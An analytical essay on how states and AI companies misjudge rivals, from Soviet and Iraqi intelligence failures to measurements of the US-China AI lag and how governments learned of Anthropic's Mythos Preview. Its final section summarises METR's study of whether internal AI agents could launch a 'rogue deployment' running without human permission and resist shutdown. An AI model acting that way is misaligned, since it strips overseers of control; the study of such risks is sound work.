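President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States closed its programme. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Many of the people who worked in it believed the Americans were cheating too.

Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the programme, describes this belief in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999). He held it himself until December 1991, when he joined a Soviet delegation that inspected former American weapons sites and found them abandoned or converted to other work. He writes that officials in Moscow still wanted a report saying the Americans had a programme. He left his job soon after and moved to the United States.

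The belief suited Soviet officials because it justified their budgets and their breach of the treaty. They also found it plausible, since they knew from their own conduct how easily a state could hide such work inside civilian laboratories. Secrecy within the programme made the belief harder to challenge.

The United States may have helped to cause the error. Raymond Garthoff, a historian of American intelligence estimates, reported in 2000 that US agencies had used double agents to feed Moscow false information that a secret American programme was continuing. If so, some Soviet officials were responding reasonably to planted evidence. It is unclear how much the false information influenced the Soviet decision to expand its own programme.

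Western governments made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviet programme for years. They had suspicions, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they understood the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

### What Saddam Hussein believed

Historians know an unusual amount about Saddam Hussein's misjudgements because the United States captured his files and many of his officials in 2003. The resulting study drew on interviews with dozens of senior Iraqis and on hundreds of thousands of documents, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray, its main authors, published their findings in the 2006 article *Saddam's Delusions*.

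Saddam modelled himself on Stalin, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Saddam Hussein* (2007), and his officials, like Stalin's, had reason to be careful. Woods and his colleagues write that when Saddam asked for candid advice in 1982, a minister suggested that he step down temporarily. Saddam had the minister killed, and the minister's wife received the body in pieces.

By the mid-1990s, most people near Saddam Hussein's inner circle recognised that everyone was lying to everyone else. An air defence officer told researchers that officers had lied to one another from first lieutenant upwards until the lies reached Saddam. As a result, Saddam had little idea how weak his army had become.

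Saddam understood the United States just as poorly. An account in the Foreign Service Journal (2010), by someone who dealt with senior Iraqis in the 1990s, says he kept believing until 1998 that relations with Washington might soften. By 2003 he was counting on France and Russia to prevent an invasion, and if one came, he expected the Americans' fear of casualties to limit it. He worried more about an uprising at home than about an invasion.

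Iraq's leadership kept receiving reports of success after the invasion began. In late March 2003, with American forces deep inside Iraq, Saddam apparently still thought the war was going as he had expected. The study concluded that he and those around him believed "virtually every word" of their own propaganda (quoted in Sieff, 2006, *Saddam Only Ever Dreamt About WMDs*). Western reporters mocked the Iraqi information minister for announcing victories, but he was largely repeating what the leadership was hearing from the front.

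### What open governments believed about Iraq

The governments that invaded Iraq also misjudged their opponent. In an October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Duelfer Report (2004), from the American-led weapons search after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and hadn't restarted its nuclear programme. It also found that Saddam wanted to be able to resume weapons work once sanctions ended.

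Saddam had encouraged the mistake. He wanted foreign governments to believe the weapons were gone, so that they would lift the sanctions, but he wanted Iran to believe he might still have them. He told his ruling council that Iraq had none, but refused to remove all doubt because he thought that might encourage Israel to attack. Some members of his circle never stopped believing that Iraq had the weapons. An Iraqi general who confided in a spy could therefore have said, sincerely but wrongly, that the weapons still existed.

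In the last months before the war, Saddam decided to cooperate fully with inspectors, but he had lied so often that nobody believed him, as Opinio Juris' *What Was Saddam Thinking?* (2006) recounts. Fearon described this problem, in which a state that gains from bluffing has trouble convincing anyone when it tells the truth.

But the analysts could have done better with what they had. Much of the case that Iraq had biological weapons came from a single Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, and German intelligence gave the Americans very little access to him. Experts at the Department of Energy doubted that some aluminium tubes Iraq had bought were for enriching uranium, and the State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme at all. Their dissents appeared in the estimate but didn't change its main conclusions.

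A presidential commission reported in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. It found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, though it said the atmosphere had not encouraged scepticism. The agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, which made them wary of doing so again.

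Jervis was less critical of the agencies in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). He argued that better analysis would have made them much less certain, but probably wouldn't have led them to conclude that Iraq had no weapons. Given Saddam's record of concealment, he thought active programmes were the most plausible explanation for Saddam's behaviour. If Jervis is right, the agencies' worst fault was overconfidence.

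### Do open institutions judge better?

Iraq shows that open governments can fail badly too, so a list of dictators' mistakes can't establish that closed leaderships are worse. Jost's book contains the best comparative evidence. He classifies governments by how information reaches the leader. In integrated institutions, diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers advise the leader together and can check one another's reports. In siloed institutions, each agency reports to the leader but can't see what the others report. Fragmented institutions largely shut the agencies out, so officials have little reason to gather information.

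His data cover 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. Since the Second World War, states have fallen short of their goals in over half of the crises they started. States with integrated institutions were significantly less likely than other states to start a crisis and then miss their main objectives. Mastro (2025), in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, a review of the book, considers this statistical work's biggest contribution to be its finding that these arrangements predict decision-making in crises better than whether the state is a democracy.

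Jost's cases also show what officials knew when their leaders went ahead.

| Decision | What the leader expected | What officials knew or feared |
|---|---|---|
| Nehru sets up outposts on the disputed border with China, 1961 | China was unlikely to retaliate | Defence advisers feared India couldn't hold the outposts |
| Johnson escalates in Vietnam, 1965 | Escalation offered the best hope of winning | War games forecast that bombing wouldn't end North Vietnam's support for the insurgency |
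| Mao ambushes Soviet forces on the border, 1969 | Moscow would ease tensions | Diplomats doubted that the Soviet threat was so severe |
| Sharif approves Pakistan's incursion into Kashmir, 1999 | Other countries wouldn't respond strongly | Diplomats knew that other countries were unlikely to accept it |

Mao is a useful test case because he led China under both kinds of arrangement. In 1962 he feared an invasion from Taiwan and consulted the foreign ministry as well as the army. The diplomats suspected that the United States was not behind the plan. They asked the Americans through a channel in Warsaw and received a reassuring answer, which President Kennedy had personally approved. Mao mobilised troops but didn't attack.

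By 1969 Mao had wrecked the foreign policy bureaucracy in the Cultural Revolution, his campaign against supposedly disloyal officials. He ordered the ambush of Soviet troops that year to make the Soviets back off. They escalated instead, and by autumn were making veiled nuclear threats. Jost says that Soviet records from before the ambush contain no sign that an attack on China was coming. The 1962 and 1969 crises differ in other ways, though. China was in the middle of an economic disaster in 1962, which may have made Mao more cautious regardless of what his diplomats told him.

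Deng Xiaoping's invasion of Vietnam in 1979 was more clearly a misjudgement of capability. Deng wanted to repeat China's quick defeat of India in 1962, but the Cultural Revolution had badly damaged his army. Officials were afraid to speak candidly in formal meetings, and most of the good information reached him informally in January, after he had committed himself to invading. The army eventually took its objectives, but so slowly and with such heavy losses that Vietnam's leaders concluded they had taught China a lesson.

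Leaders put up with bad information because well-informed officials can leak, oppose them in public or help to remove them. President Johnson thought the National Security Council leaked "like a sieve", so he moved important decisions on Vietnam to a small Tuesday lunch to protect his domestic programme. Jost finds that nearly two in five leaders since 1946 changed their institutions from one type to another, most of them years after taking office. A leadership that once judged its rivals well can therefore become closed under the same leader.

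Mastro questions how much institutions can explain. Jost treats the officials' information in his cases as clear and correct, but officials are often guessing too, and agencies read the same facts differently. A leader can also reject an accurate report because it contradicts what he already believes, as Stalin did. Nobody knows which arrangements work fastest in a crisis, when the leader may have to decide within hours.

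The statistics also don't establish whether leaders misjudged their odds, because a leader may knowingly accept poor odds and fail, or start a crisis on false beliefs and get lucky. Jost therefore looks at patterns over many crises instead of judging single decisions by their results. Still, leaders who shut out their officials may also take the most risks, which could explain some of the difference.

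### From governments to AI companies

Jost's data are about governments, so applying them to AI companies is an extrapolation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a related argument about companies in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He warns that if a company automated its AI research in secret, a small group of insiders would decide whether its systems were under control, and most of the experts who might spot a mistake wouldn't know enough to object.

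Kokotajlo mainly worries that the company would misjudge its own AI, whereas Stalin and Saddam misjudged foreign enemies. Staff also face much weaker pressure than the two dictators' subordinates did. Employees who bring bad news may lose their jobs or their shares, but they can move to a competitor or go to the press. Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and criticised it publicly.

An organisation can also keep secrets from outsiders without stopping bad news from spreading internally. British intelligence worked in strict secrecy in 1943 and still judged the German bomb programme correctly.

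## How accurately have the United States, China and AI companies judged one another's AI?

American companies have built every model at the frontier of AI since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmark results into a single index. The best Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months on that index, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. American opinion shifted much more over the same years, as officials, investors and commentators described China as far behind, level, or on course to win.

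### Adoption and chips in 2023

In September 2023 the political scientist Jeffrey Ding told the Senate Intelligence Committee that American analysts were overestimating China's ability to put AI to use. South China Morning Post's *China’s adoption of AI isn’t as great as Washington fears* reports that he based this on China's slow adoption of comparable technologies such as cloud computing and industrial software. Ding also said ChatGPT did better than Chinese models even on Chinese-language prompts. Another witness, Benjamin Jensen, argued that ideological limits on training data held Chinese developers back.

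Ding's point about adoption has held up fairly well, although many people still believe the opposite. In October 2026 the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd said China was many steps ahead in applying AI to its economy. A *Foreign Affairs* article disagreed the following month, according to Minval Politika's summary. American firms use cloud services more than twice as much as Chinese firms do, and the American market for business software is about ten times the size of China's. Some small Chinese hospitals tried to use DeepSeek's models but found they had no computer systems that could collect the necessary data. The handicaps that Ding and Jensen described in building models were less lasting, as DeepSeek showed 16 months after they testified.

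On the day of that hearing, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told a House committee that the government had no evidence China could make seven-nanometre chips "at scale". (The figure refers to a generation of chip manufacturing, and smaller is more advanced.) The Chinese technology company Huawei had just started selling a phone with such a chip despite American export controls, so China could clearly make some. Raimondo's statement was only about making them in large numbers, so it is hard to call it a misjudgement, though a listener could easily have heard it as reassurance.

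Three years later, estimates of China's total computing power still differ by a factor of two. Dan Wang estimates in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (November 2026) that the United States has roughly seven times as much as China. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it at about 16 times. There is less doubt about individual chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* lists Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT at two petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second) in its fastest mode, against 50 for Nvidia's Rubin. Rubin also has twice the memory.

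### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company little known abroad, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 works through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, and DeepSeek claimed to have trained it for about $6 million. The investor Marc Andreessen said R1 was AI's Sputnik moment. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and according to 80,000 Hours, everyone was suddenly saying that China had caught up.

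Some evidence supported this. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that in February 2025 R1 came within five points of the leading American model on Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. But OpenAI had released its first model of this kind, o1-preview, four months before R1, and Epoch's index has never shown a gap smaller than four months. The $6 million covered only the final training run of the model on which DeepSeek built R1, not earlier research or failed experiments, so comparing it with an American company's whole development budget made DeepSeek look far cheaper than it was.

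Andreessen compared R1 to Sputnik and, as with Sputnik, people inferred too much from one impressive feat. R1 showed that DeepSeek's engineers could do a great deal with limited computing power, but it was weak evidence that China could keep pace with the United States. In November 2025 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K2 Thinking. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main AI testing body, judged it the best Chinese model so far, but only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model and still behind the leading American ones.

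### "Beating China by a lot"

In June 2026 President Trump said "we're beating China by a lot" on AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* contrasted his remark with a report, apparently from officials, that China and Japan had narrowed the gap faster than intelligence agencies anticipated. The agencies' forecast isn't public, so outsiders can't tell what it measured or how wrong it was.

Trump's claim is also hard to assess because he gave no number. His former AI adviser David Sacks has put the lead at "only six to nine months" and concluded that every month counts. Trump and Sacks may well have had the same estimate in mind and disagreed only about whether the lead was large.

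At least one official measurement moved in China's favour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calculated that leading open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (reported in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and claimed it was comparable to the best American models. American companies had appeared comfortably ahead for months, Duncan wrote in the Washington Post. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said the new model had "all but erased" the American lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, the report said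 K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China was six to eight months behind.

A week after the release, the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had given models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and asked them to build working attacks. The most capable models took full control of the target in an average of 20 cases, while K3 never did. In a simulated break-in to a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, and the best American models completed 28.5.

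In a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire interpreted these results as a lag of about six months in cyber capabilities. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought K3 was at least four months behind overall, and most likely six, and that its benchmark scores overstated its capabilities.

The joint evaluation covered only cyber skills, so it couldn't refute Fedasiuk's claim about general ability. Even its overall cyber score for K3 had a wide margin of error, because the testers estimated it from a single benchmark. Later releases did more to weaken Fedasiuk's claim. K3 ranked third in the world in July on an index compiled by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, but had fallen to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable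 5.2 scored 65 on the index and Moonshot's newest model scored 47, although a recent change of method had slightly lowered the Chinese models' scores.

When R1 and K3 came out, people compared them with American models that were already weeks or months old and would soon have successors. The gap between Chinese and American models is smallest on the day of a Chinese release, which is also when journalists and investors are most attentive. People who form a view then will tend to overestimate China.

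But Americans can also be surprised because they watch too few companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading frontier developers in the United States and a changing group of dozens of strong developers in China. An analyst who followed Alibaba and Baidu closely in 2024 could still have missed DeepSeek.

A model that is several months behind can still do harm. K3 completed the whole simulated break-in in one of ten attempts, and the institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once it had initial access.

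### What China says about American AI

There is much less public evidence of what Chinese leaders believe about American AI. On 9 October 2026, the state newspaper China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* that the performance gap had narrowed to around 3%, the lowest on record.

Percentages like this are easy to misread, because they depend on where the rating scale starts and can't be converted into months. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap on Arena at 2.7% in March 2026, when the leading American model had 1,503 points and the leading Chinese model 1,464. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point difference means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, voters' preferences would be the same but the gap would fall to 1.6%.

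China's security minister, Chen Yixin, emphasised American strength. In an article in September 2026, he named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of AI that makes it easier to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The two messages are compatible, since a country can be catching up with a rival and still fear the rival's AI. But a state newspaper has reason to report progress and a security ministry has reason to report threats, so neither message is good evidence of what the leadership privately thinks.

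### Companies that surprised one another

Companies also misjudge competitors in their own country. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks Google's management had declared a "code red". Google's engineers had already built a similar chatbot, LaMDA, but the company had held it back, partly because it feared that false answers would hurt its reputation. Google therefore knew that such a system was possible, but it seems to have misjudged how soon a smaller company would release one and how much the public would want it.

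Three years later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" of his own. Google had released Gemini 3 in November 2025 with strong benchmark results, and in early December Altman told staff to put other projects aside and improve ChatGPT. Such an alarm shows that managers saw a threat, but not what they had expected. They may have foreseen the competitor's model and used the phrase to get staff to hurry.

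### Why measurements of the lead differ

By mid-2026 several organisations had published estimates of how far Chinese or open-weight models trailed. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Two months later it published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from another Chinese company. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used Artificial Analysis's index to estimate the gap.

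| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| UK AISI, in Clark | Open-weight and closed models, narrow cyber tasks | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's tests | About 8 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek's own figures | About 2 |
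| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all tests | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber tests | About 4 |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |

CAISI calculates its figures with a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, then rescales the abilities so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

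DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times better. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for an American model with ability similar to V4's. It chose GPT-5, which was released about eight months before V4.

The results depend heavily on the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. This may be because questions from public tests, or close copies of them, end up in training data. Developers may also train for the kinds of task in well-known benchmarks, or report only the tests they did well on. V4 also did badly on a CAISI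 cyber test that uses publicly available challenges, which suggests that selective reporting explains part of the difference.

CAISI isn't a disinterested judge of Chinese models. Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate them, and its parent agency's work includes advancing American leadership in AI. But it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. AISI and CAISI also separately found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills matched those of Opus 4.6, which was released about four months earlier. CAISI probably wouldn't have published that finding if it were trying to exaggerate the American lead.

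CAISI downloaded V4 and GLM-5.2 and ran them on servers it controlled, so the answers it tested could not have come from another company's model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some of their users' requests to Claude. If that is true, some people who were impressed by a Chinese model were reading Claude's answers.

Even testers who agree on every score can report different gaps between American and Chinese models. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, companies release models weeks or months apart, and the scores rarely match exactly. A tester who counts from the nearest American model above the Chinese one will get too short a gap, and one who counts from the nearest below will get too long a gap. Instead, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's results and measure the distance between the lines.

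Measuring a developer's lag by when a rival reached the same score also hides how far it still has to go. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index 3.4 months after an OpenAI model reached that level. By the time GLM-5.2 did so, Claude Fable 5 already had 60. The 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long GLM-5.2's developer will need to reach 60. If American progress is speeding up, the same number of months will cover a larger difference in ability. Mowshowitz made this point about K3 when he wrote that the gap was fewer months than before, but that the months were "denser".

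The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, compared with four months on Epoch's general index. Clark notes that AISI found a longer lag on simulated network attacks than on short cyber tasks. A government worried about hacking and a company worried about losing customers could therefore have different estimates and both be right.

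### What the measurements leave out

All these comparisons cover only models that testers could obtain. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios it was quite possible that the Chinese had very good private models, and that it would be arrogant to assume otherwise. American companies also keep some models private, so the true lead could be larger or smaller than the lead measured between public models.

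A benchmark score also doesn't show how a model acquired its abilities. It may have gained some through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers often do this legitimately, for example to make a smaller version of their own model, according to a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank (CNAS, 2026). The report distinguishes this from adversarial distillation, in which a developer extracts abilities from a competitor's model without permission.

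Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported such extraction by Chinese firms. In the most detailed account, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The White House later said Moonshot had trained K3 partly on data taken from American companies, using banned American chips in Thailand. On 8 September the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation. Beijing called the claims unfounded, said many AI companies use distillation and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

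If the accusations are true, the measured gap may make Chinese companies look more capable than they would be without access to American models, though nobody knows by how much. Heffernan reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. On this estimate, distillation removes roughly half of that lead, leaving the 6.5 months observed.

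The estimate is sensitive to the 16-fold figure. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling counts equally, the calculation implies about 3.25 months of lead per doubling. With Dan Wang's sevenfold figure, the expected lead would be only about nine months, leaving less than three months of catching up to attribute to distillation instead of six and a half. More efficient engineering might account for some of that. War on the Rocks also warns that separating distillation from the other causes of China's progress would be complicated.

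Events in late 2026 may provide better evidence. American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, and the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese firms through data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware reported in November that the gap, then three to six months, could grow to as much as nine. But because both changes came at about the same time, a wider gap wouldn't show which one had caused it.

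Some critics think this comparison is the wrong one. According to Minval Politika's summary, *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, an October 2026 article in Foreign Policy likened Washington's focus on frontier models to the missile gap and argued that Beijing measures success by how widely people use AI, at home and abroad. China does well by one measure of use, as Chinese models have often topped the rankings on OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many companies' models. Adoption inside China could still be slow, because foreign developers can use cheap Chinese models even if Chinese hospitals can't.

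The opposite mistake is to count every Chinese strength as a sign of better models. Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans keep believing China is catching up because they mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. Stories about prominent researchers returning to China are also misleading. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

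### Who gains from the image of a close race?

In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* presents this as an early example of a habit that spread through the industry.

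Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which supplies AI companies with training data, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Heffernan reports a later comparison in which American private investment in AI in 2025 was more than 23 times China's, though this leaves out much Chinese state funding. Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and in January 2025 Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

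Other companies have used China to argue against regulation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests, would let China take the lead. After R1 appeared, Sacks cited it as proof that Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's order on AI. OpenAI's submission to the government's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in every policy proposal.

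This is good evidence that companies promoted the race and stood to gain from it, but weaker evidence that they caused the policies or didn't believe what they said. Transformer accepts that some advocates are sincere. The companies' interests also conflict. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips in China, calls export controls misguided, while Anthropic wants stricter ones.

Anthropic has argued publicly that China stays close to the United States in AI because it evades export controls and distils American models. It says that if the United States and its allies stopped both, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would also make it easier to engage Chinese experts on safety. Anthropic sells closed models, so the argument favours its business, but the measurements support its premise that China is only months behind.

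The claim that China's government is racing towards AGI has less support. Several Chinese chief executives say they want to build AGI, and the government's latest five-year plan mentions exploring paths to it. But the government's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. Beijing has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which Transformer considers necessary for a serious state-led attempt to build AGI. American companies may therefore have been roughly right about China's capabilities but exaggerated its government's intentions.

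Better measurement of the United States' lead over China wouldn't settle how large a lead it needs before it can slow AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be to slow down comfortably, nobody had a clear answer.

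## What do governments fail to see inside AI companies?

CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's V4 Pro and tested it without needing anyone's permission, but it needs an American company's cooperation to test that company's unreleased models. A government can therefore know more about a rival country's open-weight models than about the best models at home, and it has to rely largely on its own companies to find out how far ahead they are.

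### From training to release

A developer starts learning about a model long before outsiders do. During training, staff can follow its test scores and compare them with those of earlier models. Anthropic does this with an index built from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Officials can estimate how much computing power a company has, but they can't tell from that how a particular training run turned out.

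Employees use a new model in their own work before its public release, often for weeks or months, as Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues describe in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Until then, governments mostly learn what the company chooses to tell them, although California, New York and the EU now require some reporting on internal use. Governments can learn more if the company gives a late version to outside testers, who may include a public institute. Those testers may understand the model quite well while ministers and other agencies have never heard of it. No agency can buy access and check for itself until the model is public.

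Some of what a company knows is hard to pass on even when it wants to. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that the model wasn't close to replacing its senior researchers, mainly because staff had used it heavily and seen where it fell short. Anthropic conceded that it was difficult to show outsiders the basis for this judgement, because the model did so well on formal tests. An official who saw only the scores could easily have reached the opposite conclusion.

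### When officials learned about Mythos Preview

Early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Anthropic was worried enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Staff got access on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's tests showed that the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, and gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work.

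During those six weeks, an official who wanted to know what Anthropic's models could do might have read its latest risk report. The report was accurate, but the most capable model it covered was Claude Opus 4.6, not Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did this reliably in a later version of the test.

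Anthropic hasn't published the date it first told the American government about Mythos. A spokesperson said the company had briefed senior officials on the model's offensive and defensive abilities "prior to any external release", according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. The Miami Herald cited an unnamed company official as saying these talks included CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads American civilian cyber defence.

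The earliest contact whose approximate date is publicly known was a phone call about a week before the announcement. On the call, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other companies about AI security, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reports that Mythos prompted the call. If so, senior officials knew about the model by around the end of March, five weeks after Anthropic's staff started using it.

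The government may have known about the model's hacking skills earlier, since the briefings are undated. Anthropic discovered those skills through testing, so it may not have known about them on 24 February either. The government's delay in learning about them was therefore probably shorter than six weeks, though nobody outside can say by how much.

American officials reacted quickly once the model was public. On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell met the heads of the largest American banks. RTÉ reported that the meeting was meant to make sure banks knew about the risk and were defending their systems. According to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), the White House also negotiated for access to the model, even though the administration was trying to blacklist Anthropic as a supply-chain risk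 after a dispute with the Pentagon.

The table shows how unevenly knowledge of the model spread. Most of the American entries come from Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and the last two from Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026).

| Public body | What it had |
|---|---|
| UK AISI | Tested the model and published results in April |
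| CAISI | Reportedly testing the model by 21 April |
| National Security Agency | Using the model by 21 April |
| Treasury | Still negotiating for access on 21 April |
| CISA | A briefing, but no access on 21 April |
| Chief information officers of federal agencies | Briefings on 7 and 8 May |
| House Homeland Security Committee | A briefing in mid-May |

The National Security Agency belongs to the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. More than 40 companies and organisations could try Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, but CISA, which helps to protect banks and power plants, could not. Chief information officers, who are responsible for agencies' computer systems, received briefings more than ten weeks after Anthropic's staff began using the model, though the officers may have learned the essentials from the news.

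CISA was also poorly placed to use what it learned. It had lost more than a third of its workforce, and President Trump had proposed cutting its budget by up to $707 million. Its acting director told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like". Axios couldn't establish whether this turmoil explained the agency's lack of access.

Technical staff in Britain probably knew before the announcement. AISI had early access to the model, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. Anthropic's system card also describes unnamed testers with a simulated company network that no earlier model had fully broken into, which matches what AISI later published. The date when AISI told ministers is not public. At the end of April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI's work, according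 to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

### What METR saw at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on 19 May, describes a project to examine AI models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their step-by-step reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used them and how fast progress was.

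METR examined whether AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small one, but couldn't have made it hard to shut down.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. The work included eight open-ended challenges, one of which was an attempt to hack METR's own infrastructure.

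METR's report described models as they had been at least two months before it was published. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months. Still, it argues that assessing a company at regular intervals is much more promising than assessing each model when it is released. A government that waits for a release can miss an internal model altogether.

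The companies kept considerable control over the process. Any of them could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company withdrew in addition to the four participants the report names. The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

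METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. But METR stands by its conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on some of its earlier agreements.

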